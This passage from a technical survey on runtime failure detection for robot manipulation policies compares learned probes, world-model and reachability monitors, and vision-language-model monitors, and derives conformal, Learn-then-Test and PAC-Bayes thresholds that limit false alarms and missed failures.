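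VLA-TuG outperformed SAFE-LSTM on new skills by about 9 points, or 30 percent in relative terms. The standard deviations across the eight held-out skills were 7.0 for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for SAFE-LSTM. The lead is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger on the next skill. On new tasks similar to the old ones, the two performed about the same, and SAFE-MLP was slightly better than both at 42.3.

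Errors in the onset labels could also affect this comparison. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset 2 seconds later, VLA-TuG gained 2.1 to 2.4 points on unseen LIBERO-X tasks and SAFE-LSTM gained 3.5 to 4.0, which wasn't enough to change the ranking. On the physical robot, a 1-second shift put SAFE-LSTM ahead.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which could help a robot choose a response. At the first alarm on new skills, its top prediction was correct 20 percent of the time, averaged over the types, compared with 14 percent by chance. Its top three predictions included the right type 56 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent by chance. These predictions are too unreliable for choosing a recovery automatically. Training the probe without this output and another auxiliary one raised early detection on new skills from 39.0 to 43.6, a difference within the variation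 between skills. An engineer who needs only an alarm can therefore leave both out.

### World models and reachability

A probe estimates risk from the current embedding. A world model, a network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and the planned actions, lets a monitor score states the robot hasn't reached yet. ReAP, the monitor by Liu and colleagues, assesses an action chunk this way before the robot executes it. If each chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, predicting five chunks ahead gives up to 2 seconds of warning.

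Predicting several steps ahead with a world model gives a longer warning, but errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the last. If every step increased the error by 20 percent, it would be about 2.5 times as large after five steps. A world model trained only on successes may also predict that a poor grasp will hold, because its training data contains no examples of one slipping. Engineers should therefore include failed rollouts in the training data and test the predictions separately from the risk score.

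Reachability analysis asks whether the robot can still avoid a failure. The engineer defines a safety margin l(s), which is positive in safe states and negative after a failure. The reachability value is the smallest margin the robot will experience if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

V(s) = min[l(s), maxₐ V(s′)].

Suppose a robot is sliding a cup towards the edge of a table at 4 cm per step and can reduce that speed by 1 cm per step at each step. The cup will move another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cm before it stops. If it is 10 cm from the edge, V is 10 − 6 = 4 cm and the robot can still stop it in time. If it is 5 cm from the edge, V is 5 − 6 = −1 cm, so the robot can't prevent the fall even though the cup is still on the table. An alarm is therefore useful only if it comes before V reaches zero.

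This value differs from ThriftyDAgger's risk, which depends on what the current policy will do. A state can be easy to escape with the right action and still be dangerous because the policy won't take that action. To monitor a particular policy, an engineer can replace the best action in the formula with the policy's own action. The original value is more useful for deciding when a fallback controller has to take over.

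The cutoff matters here too, because a learned value is never exact. Raising the cutoff from 0 to 2 cm would protect against errors of up to 2 cm, but it would also flag every cup resting within 2 cm of the edge. For a failure such as a badly folded towel, even the margin l(s) has no obvious physical unit, and the engineer has to train another network to compute the margin.

### Vision-language models as monitors

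A general vision-language model can compare the camera images to the instruction without being trained on the robot's failures. It might detect that the arm is holding a mug when the instruction was to pick up a bowl, even if the policy is confident and the scene is familiar. The progress check in Sentinel, the monitor by Agia and colleagues, works this way. The check can take a few seconds. That delay usually does little harm when a robot has stalled, but it is too long when a cup is about to fall.

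Park and colleagues tested the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as a monitor on LIBERO. It took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 71 percent. Their probe took 0.001 seconds and had a balanced accuracy of 84 percent, but it had the advantage of training on failures from this policy. Park and colleagues also counted a rollout as a failure if the vision-language model judged even one frame to be a failure. If the model independently misjudged 1 percent of frames, this rule would flag 63 percent of successful 100-frame rollouts. Requiring several failure judgements in a row might have helped, though it would have further delayed detection by an already slow monitor.

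In FIDeL, the image-patch monitor by Rolland and colleagues, a vision-language model examines only the anomalies that the first stage finds, and discards those it classifies as harmless. This can remove many of the novelty score's false alarms, and the model doesn't have to run at every step. But the model can't recover a failure that the first stage missed, and it may discard a real failure that the first stage found. It can therefore only leave the missed-risk rate unchanged or increase it, whereas Sentinel's progress check can reduce it.

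### Known failures and new ones

Failure labels help a monitor recognise the kinds of failure in its training data, but the evidence that they help with new kinds is much weaker. The studies of SAFE, VLA-TuG and Hide-and-Seek test on held-out tasks or skills, and a robot can miss a grasp in much the same way on a new task as on an old one. A monitor could therefore do well on unseen tasks and still miss a type of failure absent from its training data.

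The results also vary too much to predict how well a probe will work on a new robot. Park and colleagues report that their probe reached a balanced accuracy of 97 percent on unseen kitchen tasks with a physical arm, compared with 88 percent for SAFE-MLP. On unseen tasks in the simulated benchmark VLABench, their probe reached 71 percent and a nearest-neighbour score reached 70 percent. The results of SAFE's own physical tests were much weaker.

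Labeled failures become harder to collect as the policy improves. A policy that fails in 2 percent of rollouts needs about 1,500 rollouts to produce 30 failures on one task. Researchers often make the task harder to get more failures. Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half of their LIBERO-10 rollouts because both VLAs rarely failed otherwise. A probe trained on such data might learn that a blocked view means failure, which wouldn't help much when the view is clear. The engineer can check for this by testing the probe separately on rollouts with blocked and clear views.

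A better way to test whether the probe detects new kinds of failure is to leave one type out of its training data at a time. For example, the engineer trains the probe without any dropped objects, then measures how many drops it detects and how early. If it detects few, a novelty or action-consistency score should run alongside it, with an alarm when either the probe or the score crosses its threshold, as in ThriftyDAgger. The extra false alarms are worth accepting until the robot has failed often enough, and in enough different ways, for the probe to detect most of the failures left out of training.

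## Setting the threshold to limit false alarms

When engineers have few recorded failures, they usually set a monitor's threshold from successful rollouts, so that a new success will rarely cross it. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold by ranking scores from a calibration set of these rollouts, and it limits the false-alarm rate whatever distribution the scores follow. The limit has to apply to whole rollouts rather than single steps.

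### From steps to rollouts

Suppose an engineer pools the scores from every step of the successful rollouts and picks a threshold that 1 percent of them exceed. In a new successful rollout of 200 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

Correlation between steps lowers this figure by an unknown amount. The engineer could set the threshold so that only 0.026 percent of steps exceed it, which would cause false alarms in 5 percent of rollouts if steps were independent. Because steps are correlated, that threshold would be higher than necessary, and the monitor would miss more failures.

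Some published monitors use per-step thresholds. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, score the disagreement between successive action chunks and let 0.1 percent of the frames from successful runs exceed the threshold. If each run had 1,000 independent frames, 63 percent of successful runs would still raise a false alarm. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, but the guarantee would cover only a single frame, and only if frames from one run were no more alike than frames from different runs. On their cup-and-box task, the highest scores in failed runs were far above those in successful runs, so the exact threshold hardly mattered, but it could matter a great deal on a task where those scores are closer together.

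The solution is to reduce each successful rollout to one number, its highest score:

M = maxₜ s(t).

With a constant threshold η, a rollout triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum novelty score M exceeds η. Ranking the maxima from different rollouts accounts for the correlation between steps without measuring it.

### Ranking the maxima

Suppose the engineer has the maxima from N successful rollouts and wants to limit false alarms in the next success. The rollouts are *exchangeable* if they are equally likely in any order, as when the same policy repeats the same task under the same conditions. Without ties, the new maximum is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. If M₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest calibration maximum, the new one stays at or below it by taking one of the lowest k places, so

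P(M_new ≤ M₍ₖ₎) = k/(N + 1).

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, this probability must be at least 1 − α. The engineer therefore uses

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and sets the threshold to M₍ₖ₎. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the same short proof and note that the limit still holds if there are ties.

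Huang and colleagues calibrated their surgical monitor with 19 successful rollouts per task and a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Here k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. A new success triggers an alarm only if its maximum is the highest of the 20, which has a 1 in 20 chance.

Nineteen rollouts is also the smallest calibration set that can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. With 18, the formula calls for the 19th-smallest maximum, which doesn't exist, so only an infinite threshold has the guarantee. A 1 percent target takes 99 rollouts. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over targets from 1 to 10 percent, but they had 10 rollouts for each physical task, which can't guarantee a rate below 1/11, or about 9 percent. An ordinary percentile function gives no sign of this problem because it returns a finite number for any set. Even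 with 19 maxima, the 95th percentile it returns may be just above the 18th smallest, and the false-alarm rate could then be close to 10 percent.

Calibration rollouts should come from the policy, not from human demonstrators. Huang and colleagues found that the median highest score was 2 to 8 percent lower in successful policy rollouts than in demonstrations, so a threshold set from demonstrations would probably have been too high. The calibration rollouts should also be separate from those used to train the score, because a network tends to give its own training data low novelty scores, which makes the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts for both in FIPER, and acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate ones.

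If two scores each have a 5 percent false-alarm target, an AND rule, which raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds, also keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent. With an OR rule, which raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold, the rate can reach 10 percent. To keep it at or below 5 percent, the engineer needs a 2.5 percent target for each score and at least 39 calibration rollouts.

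### An average over calibration sets

If many engineers each recorded 19 successes, they would get different thresholds, and their monitors would have different false-alarm rates. The guarantee limits only the average of these rates. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes it as holding "on average over the randomness in the calibration set". An engineer who deploys one monitor has only one calibration set, so that monitor's false-alarm rate may exceed the limit.

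With 19 independent rollouts, the true false-alarm rate exceeds x only if all 19 maxima fall within the lowest 1 − x of the distribution, which has probability (1 − x)¹⁹. This probability is 10 percent when x = 0.114, so one calibration set in ten gives a true false-alarm rate above about 11 percent. The rate exceeds the 5 percent target in 38 percent of sets.

For other ranks, if no scores are tied, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(N + 1 − k, k) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as α(1 − α)/(N + 2), so quadrupling the calibration set roughly halves the standard deviation. The table shows the results for a 5 percent target.

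| Calibration rollouts | Threshold | One set in ten gives a rate below | One set in ten gives a rate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th maximum | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| 99 | 95th maximum | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| 999 | 950th maximum | 4.1% | 5.9% |

An engineer can also choose a threshold that gives confidence in the false-alarm rate of the one monitor that will be deployed. If the threshold is the largest of the maximum novelty scores from 45 rollouts, the chance that the monitor's true false-alarm rate exceeds 5 percent is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 percent. This higher threshold lowers the average false-alarm rate to 1/46, or about 2 percent, but the monitor will probably miss more failures.

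Huang and colleagues tested how much the choice of calibration set affected detection. For each task, they randomly split 39 successful rollouts into 19 for calibration and 20 for testing, and repeated this 500 times. With the wrist camera, the monitor detected an average of 94.9 percent of failures, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. New rollouts might have produced more variation, since every split reused the same 39 per task. The false-alarm rate also varied with the training seed, averaging 4.7 percent across four seeds with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, compared with 2.5 percent for the main model.

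### A threshold that changes with time

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the normal stage of the task with the highest scores. Suppose that on the Square task the score is usually about 2 while the arm approaches the peg and about 6 during the insertion, and the threshold is 8. If the gripper drops the square during the approach and the score jumps to 5, the monitor raises no alarm, although 5 is far above normal for that stage.

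Xu and colleagues, in FAIL-Detect, and Römer and colleagues, in FIPER, address this with a functional band, which they adapt from statistical work by Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini. The engineer divides the successful rollouts into two groups. The first supplies the mean score μ(t) and a measure of spread w(t) at each step. For each rollout in the second group, the engineer finds the largest deviation above the mean, relative to the spread:

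D = maxₜ [s(t) − μ(t)] / w(t).

The engineer then ranks these deviations as before, with N now the size of the second group. If h is the k-th smallest deviation, the threshold is

η(t) = μ(t) + h·w(t).

A rollout crosses this threshold at some step exactly when D > h. The band is therefore the rollout-maximum method applied to a rescaled score, and it has the same guarantee for the whole rollout. In the example, if w is 0.5 during the approach and 1 during the insertion, and h is 2, the threshold is 3 during the approach and 8 during the insertion. The monitor therefore detects the dropped square.

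Anyone implementing the band should check the sign of the deviation. Xu and colleagues' appendix gives it as the mean minus the score, which would measure how far the score falls below the mean. Römer and colleagues use the absolute deviation, which is valid but lets unusually low scores widen the band for no benefit.

Dividing the data weakens the guarantee that a small calibration set can give. When Xu and colleagues calibrated the spill task with the green towel, they used 4 successful rollouts for the mean and 10 for the band's width, so the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee was 1/11. The mean and spread can also come from data outside the calibration set. Huang and colleagues took the shape of their bands from expert demonstrations, which would leave all 19 successful rollouts for the ranking.

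The band compares step 80 of a new rollout with step 80 of earlier ones, so it works best when successful rollouts have similar timing. If the robot needs a second attempt to grasp the square, it inserts the square later, and a normal insertion score of 6 may exceed a threshold that has already dropped to suit the arm's retreat. If the calibration set includes such retries, the guarantee still holds, but the band must widen to cover them and loses much of its advantage. Römer and colleagues suggest a constant threshold for tasks that a robot can complete with different timings.

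Rollouts of unequal length cause a related problem. Rollouts on Römer and colleagues' chair task averaged 8 steps, but the longest had 22, so an engineer would have few scores for setting a threshold at step 15. The engineer could pad the shorter rollouts by repeating their last score. The late thresholds would then be based mostly on robots that had already finished, so the monitor may flag a robot that is merely slow.

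Another option is to end the band at the length of the longest calibration rollout and raise an alarm if a new rollout lasts longer. By the ranking argument, a new successful rollout outlasts all N calibration rollouts with probability at most 1/(N + 1). With 19 calibration rollouts, this can add as much as 5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, so the engineer should count it toward the target rate. A constant threshold doesn't need padding or alignment.

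### Constant thresholds and bands compared

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold on the same 320 failures and 80 successes, with a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Their own score measures how poorly the latest image fits a network's predictions from the preceding images and actions, where the network was trained on successes. They count misses using their at-or-after-onset rule.

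| Score | Missed, constant | Missed, band | False alarms, constant | False alarms, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' score, wrist camera | 4.4% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues' score, fixed camera | 53.8% | 49.4% | 0% | 5.0% |
| logpZO, wrist camera | 38.1% | 34.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Random network distillation, wrist camera | 57.8% | 57.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 70.6% | 90.0% | 0% | 17.5% |

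The band helped logpZO slightly and made action-chunk entropy much worse. Most differences in false alarms are only one to four rollouts. But entropy gave false alarms on 14 of 80 rollouts (17.5 percent), which would be unlikely if the conditions for the guarantee held, even with small calibration sets.

FIPER's results, given earlier, favour the band a little more. With the AND rule, the band missed 13 fewer of every 100 failures than the constant threshold but raised 3 more false alarms per 100 successes. Both false-alarm rates were more than twice the average target of 5.5 percent, which Römer and colleagues attribute to the altered scenes in their tests. The per-step threshold missed the fewest failures under that rule, but it has no guarantee for a whole rollout.

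The largest gain in speed came from STAC, whose score is a running total. A constant threshold must be above the total reached by the end of a long successful rollout, so a failing rollout may take a long time to cross it. A band compares the total with what is normal at the same step. On Square under ordinary conditions, Xu and colleagues found that a band cut STAC's average detection time from 352 to 119 steps, compared with 151 steps for a successful rollout. Detection was faster in all eight simulated settings, but weighted accuracy improved in only five. With the camera bump, weighted accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.46 on the hammer task and from 0.26 to 0.05 on the can task. They don't report misses and false alarms separately for this comparison, so the band may be faster partly because it raises alarms that would also sound in successful rollouts.

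A constant threshold is the better starting point when calibration rollouts are scarce or their timing varies. A time-varying band is worth testing when the score is a running total or follows the same pattern in nearly every successful rollout.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The choice of target α depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If a robot completes 400 rollouts a day, a 5 percent target would produce about 20 false alarms a day, and a 1 percent target about 4. Xu and colleagues tried ten targets between 1 and 20 percent with random network distillation. Weighted accuracy was highest at 20 percent on Square under ordinary conditions and at 1 percent on the hammer task with the camera bump, so they conclude that no single target is best.

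A guarantee on false alarms does not limit missed failures, because the threshold is calculated only from successful rollouts. The calculation would give the same threshold whether failures scored higher or lower than successes. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false-alarm target, and one that raises alarms in a random 5 percent of rollouts meets a 5 percent target but misses 95 percent of failures.

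Two scores can both meet a false-alarm target and still miss very different shares of failures. Huang and colleagues calibrated two wrist-camera scores from the same network on the same rollouts, with a false-alarm target of 5 percent. Both had false-alarm rates below the target, but the score in the table missed 4 percent of failures, while a score based on the network's uncertainty about its predictions missed 96 percent. To limit misses as well, an engineer has to calibrate on failures, as Feldman and colleagues do.

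## Bounding the missed-risk rate

To limit the share of failures that a monitor misses, an engineer has to calibrate it on failures, since successful rollouts don't show what scores the monitor gives to failures. Without examples of failure, the only way to be sure of catching nearly all failures is to raise an alarm nearly every time.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, put a number on this. Suppose a monitor ranks each new score among the scores of T recorded failures, and its miss rate must stay at or below ε whatever distribution the scores follow. Its false-alarm rate is then at least

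1 − (T + 1)ε.

With no recorded failures and a 5 percent target for misses, the monitor has to flag at least 95 percent of safe situations. Nine recorded failures lower this minimum to 50 percent, and 19 lower it to zero. The proof covers only monitors that use the order of the scores, but Luo and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for all monitors.

With enough failures, the ranking method used for false alarms can also bound the missed-risk rate. The engineer takes the highest score from each of T failed rollouts and sets the threshold to the j-th smallest of these maxima, where j is ε(T + 1) rounded down and ε is the target miss rate. With 19 failures and a 5 percent target, the threshold is the smallest maximum, and a new failure has a 1 in 20 chance of staying at or below it and being missed. If the engineer uses only the scores up to failure onset, the same calculation bounds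 the early miss rate.

Luo and colleagues apply this idea to a driver alert. A model predicts where nearby cars will be, the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, and the threshold comes only from recorded situations that turned out to be unsafe. Most of their experiments used about 50 such situations. On real driving data the miss rate stayed below its limit, and in many setups the false-alarm rate was under 1 percent. With a worse prediction model, the limit on misses would still hold, but there would be more false alarms.

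### Raising an alarm near past errors

For a driver alert, the distance to the next car is an obvious danger score. For many robot tasks, nobody can write down such a score, so Feldman and colleagues learn it from a person who watches rollouts, usually in simulation, and stops any that look unsafe. Their software stores each state where the person stopped a rollout as an error state, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance r of any error state.

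To set r, the software finds the distance from each error state xᵢ to the nearest of the others:

αᵢ = min over j ≠ i of d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

It sorts these N distances and takes the k-th smallest as r, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as before. Suppose a person has stopped a drone at four points along a corridor, at 0, 1, 3 and 7 metres. The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 2 and 4 metres. For a target miss rate of 40 percent, k = ⌈5 × 0.6⌉ = 3, so r is 2 metres and the monitor raises an alarm when the drone is within 2 metres of any of the four points.

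The conformal guarantee still holds here even though the same four points both define the danger zone and set its size, a reuse of data that would normally invalidate it. Suppose the next error happens at 4 metres. Comparing each of the five points with the other four gives distances of 1, 1, 1 and 3 for the old points and 1 for the new one. This comparison treats all five points alike, so the ranking argument applies, and the new point's distance is at or below the k-th smallest of the old points' distances with probability at least k/(N + 1).

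The monitor can't calculate those distances in advance, because they depend on where the next error happens. But adding a point can only shorten the other points' nearest-neighbour distances or leave them unchanged. The distances calculated from the recorded errors alone, 1, 1, 2 and 4, are thus at least as large, and so is r. The danger zone therefore contains a new error state with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over sets of recorded errors. Feldman and colleagues prove that this probability exceeds 1 − ε by at most 2/(N + 1) if distances are the same in both directions and no two are equal, so the zone is not much larger than the guarantee requires.

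Reusing the data matters most when failures are scarce. With 25 error states, this method can guarantee a miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8 percent. When Feldman and colleagues calibrated ordinary classifiers for comparison, they had to train on 15 of the errors and keep 10 to set the threshold, which raised the lowest miss rate they could guarantee to 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

### From one state to the whole rollout

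A monitor checks every state in a rollout, and for false alarms each extra check makes the guarantee harder to keep. For misses, extra checks can only help. An unsafe rollout ends at an error state because that is where the person stops it. If the monitor raises no alarm during the whole rollout, it raised none at that last state either, so

P(no alarm in the rollout | unsafe) ≤ P(no alarm at the last state | unsafe) ≤ ε.

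With 25 error states and a target of ε = 20 percent, k = ⌈26 × 0.8⌉ = 21, so r is the 21st-smallest distance. At most 20 percent of unsafe rollouts should then end without an alarm. If a share π of all rollouts is unsafe, the share that becomes unsafe without warning is at most επ. For a policy that crashes in 52 percent of rollouts, the bound is 0.2 × 0.52, or 10.4 percent.

An engineer can also choose ε based on the share of unwarned failures the application can tolerate. For a set of drone flights, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated runs and stopped 52 of them. To keep unwarned failures to 5 percent of all flights, they set ε to 0.05/0.52, or 9.6 percent.

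Under the guarantee, an alarm at the error state itself counts as a detection, even though it may come too late to act on. The guarantee limits the early miss rate defined earlier, with onset at the moment the person steps in. To gain time, the person can stop rollouts sooner, or the software can save the state from several steps before the stop as the error state.

The monitor's miss rate also depends on the person's idea of safety, because it is the share of that person's stops that the monitor fails to anticipate. In the 100 simulated runs, the researcher stopped flights that passed too close above a table as well as flights that went through a ladder. Another observer would have stopped different flights. If two people disagree, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate danger zone from each person's stops and raising an alarm in either zone.

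### The cost in false alarms

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that flies to the middle of a room. Its planner does not account for four obstacles on the way, so the drone crashes in 52 percent of rollouts. They built the monitor 20 times, each time from 25 new crashes and the safe rollouts recorded alongside them, and tested it on 500 rollouts. The share of rollouts that crashed without warning stayed within επ at targets from 1/26 to 25/26.

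The miss rate over whole rollouts may be considerably lower than the bound. In a demonstration with a 20 percent target, the drone stopped at each alarm and none of 50 test rollouts ended in a crash. About 26 would have crashed without the monitor, so a 20 percent miss rate would have meant about five crashes. The proof doesn't count alarms before the last state, and these probably account for much of the difference.

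A lower target for misses means a higher rank k and a larger r, so the danger zone takes in more of the space where the drone flies safely. How many false alarms this causes depends on the measure of distance. Feldman and colleagues compared three:

| Score | Alarm when |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest error state | The robot is close to a past error |
| Distance to the nearest safe state | The robot is far from every recorded safe state |
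| Squared distance to the nearest error minus squared distance to the nearest safe state | The robot is closer to past errors than to safe states, by a calibrated margin |

All three scores kept the guarantee on misses, but the third raised the fewest false alarms across the range of targets. The second, a pure novelty detector, raised many false alarms because new flights often started far from any recorded safe flight. A novelty score can therefore provide the same guarantee on misses as a good risk score, but with more false alarms. Among standard classifiers calibrated on the same data, only a random forest with balanced classes did about as well as the third score.

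A second experiment used camera images from a simulated drone that had to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. In each of 20 repetitions, Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from 30 stopped flights and 100 safe ones and tested it on the rest. They compressed the images with PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, an autoencoder, or CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures. The monitor's average miss rate was below the target with all four methods. The two PCA methods raised the fewest false alarms, perhaps because 100 flights were too few to train a good autoencoder.

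### Failures unlike the recorded ones

The guarantee assumes that new error states come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They built monitors with a target miss rate of 5 percent from flights that started only in the lower half of the room, then tested them on flights from both halves. As crashes into the upper obstacles became more common, the miss rate rose well above the target. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent regardless of the mix of flights in the test.

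A new kind of failure therefore raises the limit on the miss rate more than a change in how often the known kinds occur. If 10 percent of failures after deployment are of a kind missing from the data, and the monitor misses all of them, the limit rises from 5 percent to 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 percent.

Changing the policy can also move its failures. When Feldman and colleagues made the drone's planner always steer around the danger zone, the drone still crashed in 32 percent of 50 rollouts, now at the corners of the obstacles, outside the zone. Crashes fell to 14 percent when they instead left the planner alone until its planned path entered the zone, then steered the drone towards a recorded safe flight. With the 10 percent target used here, at most 5.2 percent of rollouts should crash without warning, so some of the remaining crashes probably followed an alarm. The guarantee limits crashes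 without an alarm, but it doesn't show that the robot can recover once an alarm is raised.

### Confidence in a single monitor

These limits on misses, like the limit on false alarms in the previous section, are averages over many possible calibration sets. Suppose an engineer uses 25 failures only to set the threshold of an existing score, with a target miss rate of 20 percent. One in ten such sets would give a true miss rate above about 29 percent.

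Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering hardly matters to one driver, who may never face more than one imminent collision, but could matter to a company whose whole fleet misses the same hazard on the same day. They found little correlation between misses in two driving datasets.

To be confident about one particular monitor, an engineer can fix the threshold and then test it on failures that played no part in choosing it. If the true miss rate were 10 percent, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent failures would be 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 10 percent at n = 22 and below 5 percent at n = 29. The engineer can therefore certify a miss rate of at most 10 percent with 22 failures at 90 percent confidence, or with 29 at 95 percent, provided that the monitor catches every one. Each miss raises the number required:

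| Misses observed | Failures needed, 90% confidence | Failures needed, 95% confidence | Failures needed, 99.75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 29 | 57 |
| 1 | 38 | 46 | 79 |
| 2 | 52 | 61 | 98 |

Luo and colleagues argue that confidence of this kind is far more expensive than a conformal guarantee, because the number of failures has to grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Their formula, based on a general inequality for sampling error, is

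n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where 1 − δ is the confidence. For a 5 percent miss rate at 90 percent confidence, it requires 461 failures even if the monitor misses none. The exact calculation requires only 45, as it did for false alarms, and the conformal guarantee requires 19. When the monitor misses few failures or none, confidence in one monitor costs a little more than twice as many failures, which is often affordable. The engineer doesn't even need to fix the threshold in advance if it is the smallest maximum score from the 45 failures, because the same arithmetic applies.

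### Testing thresholds for both error rates

A threshold that catches nearly every failure may be useless if it also flags most successes. Podolinsky and colleagues use a method called Learn-then-Test to limit missed failures and false alarms at the same time for VLA-TuG, their failure probe. The engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a maximum early miss rate ε. The software then tests many thresholds on a calibration set of successes and failures.

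For each threshold, the software counts the number of successes with an alarm, a, and the number of failures with no alarm by onset, m. It then asks how likely such low counts would be if the true rates were only just at their limits:

p = max[ P(Bin(n_s, α) ≤ a), P(Bin(n_f, ε) ≤ m) ].

Here n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures, and Bin(n, q) is the number of errors in n independent trials with error probability q. Taking the larger of the two probabilities means that a threshold passes only if the evidence is strong for both limits.

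When many thresholds are tested, one might pass by luck. VLA-TuG has 181 candidates, ordered from low to high. The software starts at 40 of these and moves up from each until a threshold fails. It keeps the overall chance of error to 10 percent by dividing that 10 percent among the 40 starts, so a threshold passes only if p is at most 0.0025. With 90 percent confidence, every threshold that passes meets both limits on new rollouts exchangeable with the calibration set. The software picks the passing threshold with the most early detections in calibration. If none passes, it returns no threshold, which Podolinsky and colleagues call abstaining.

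Searching over many thresholds makes the test much stricter. Certifying an error rate of at most 10 percent at this level takes 57 rollouts with no errors, or 79 with one (last column of the table above). The calibration sets for LIBERO-X contained 66 to 90 successes, so a threshold could meet a 10 percent false-alarm limit only if it raised at most one false alarm. Narrowing the search to a few thresholds beforehand would reduce the data needed.

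Podolinsky and colleagues ran the method 14 times on LIBERO-X, holding out different tasks or dividing the data differently. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest early-detection target they could certify in at least half of the runs. No target met this standard with a limit of 10 percent. The last two columns below count the certified runs in which each target also held on unseen tasks.

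| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Runs certified | False-alarm limit held, unseen tasks | Early-detection target held, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

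The method abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the limit. On held-out rollouts of seen tasks, both targets held in every certified run. They held less often on unseen tasks, as expected, because those rollouts aren't exchangeable with the calibration set. Podolinsky and colleagues warn that 14 runs can show trends but not precise rates. The evidence is weaker than 14 independent runs would provide, because the runs used only ten distinct sets of unseen tasks.

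The certified targets are also weak. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of a random 15 percent of rollouts would meet the first pair exactly. The strongest early-detection target, 65 percent, allows 35 percent of failures to pass without a timely alarm and half of successes to trigger a false one. On seen tasks, VLA-TuG did better than its guarantees, averaging 39 percent early detection and 5 percent false alarms with the 15 percent false-alarm limit. But an engineer who needs a certified early miss rate of 10 percent would need a better score or have to accept far more false alarms.

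Podolinsky and colleagues contrast these results with those of the conformal threshold based on each success's maximum score, which met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71 percent of runs on seen tasks. They conclude that such methods can give a false sense of safety. But that threshold limits only the average false-alarm rate, which was at most 0.1 points above the target at every setting.

Learn-then-Test probably did better on unseen tasks mainly because it chose stricter thresholds. With a 20 percent false-alarm limit, its certified runs averaged 15.5 percent false alarms and 37 percent early detection on those tasks. The conformal threshold with a 10 percent target averaged 15.6 percent false alarms and 35 percent early detection. An engineer could therefore get much of the same protection by halving the conformal target from 20 to 10 percent, but would lose the limit on misses and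 the warning when no threshold passes.

That warning is useful when data are scarce. The physical robot's calibration sets had only 12 to 14 successes, too few to certify any pair of targets in at least half of the runs. A conformal method would still have returned a finite threshold for a false-alarm target of about 7 percent or more, but that threshold would not have limited the miss rate.

### Guarantees from learning theory

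An earlier approach limits the errors of a failure predictor using the same data that trained it. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, run a fixed policy in N sample environments, such as different arrangements of obstacles, and train a network to predict failure from recent camera images. The predictor makes an error if it raises an alarm in a successful rollout or raises none before a failure. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets,

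expected error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

KL measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point, so a predictor that adapts heavily to its data gets a looser bound. With 1,000 environments and 90 percent confidence, the bound would be 5.7 percentage points above the training error even if KL were zero. But the engineer doesn't have to hold out any failures, and the bound applies with high confidence to the specific predictor that training produced.

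When failures are rare, a bound on overall error may barely constrain the miss rate. Farid and colleagues therefore also derive separate bounds for false alarms and misses, and let the engineer weight misses more heavily during training. In tests with a drone avoiding obstacles and an arm grasping objects, they report that the bounds were close to the measured error rates.

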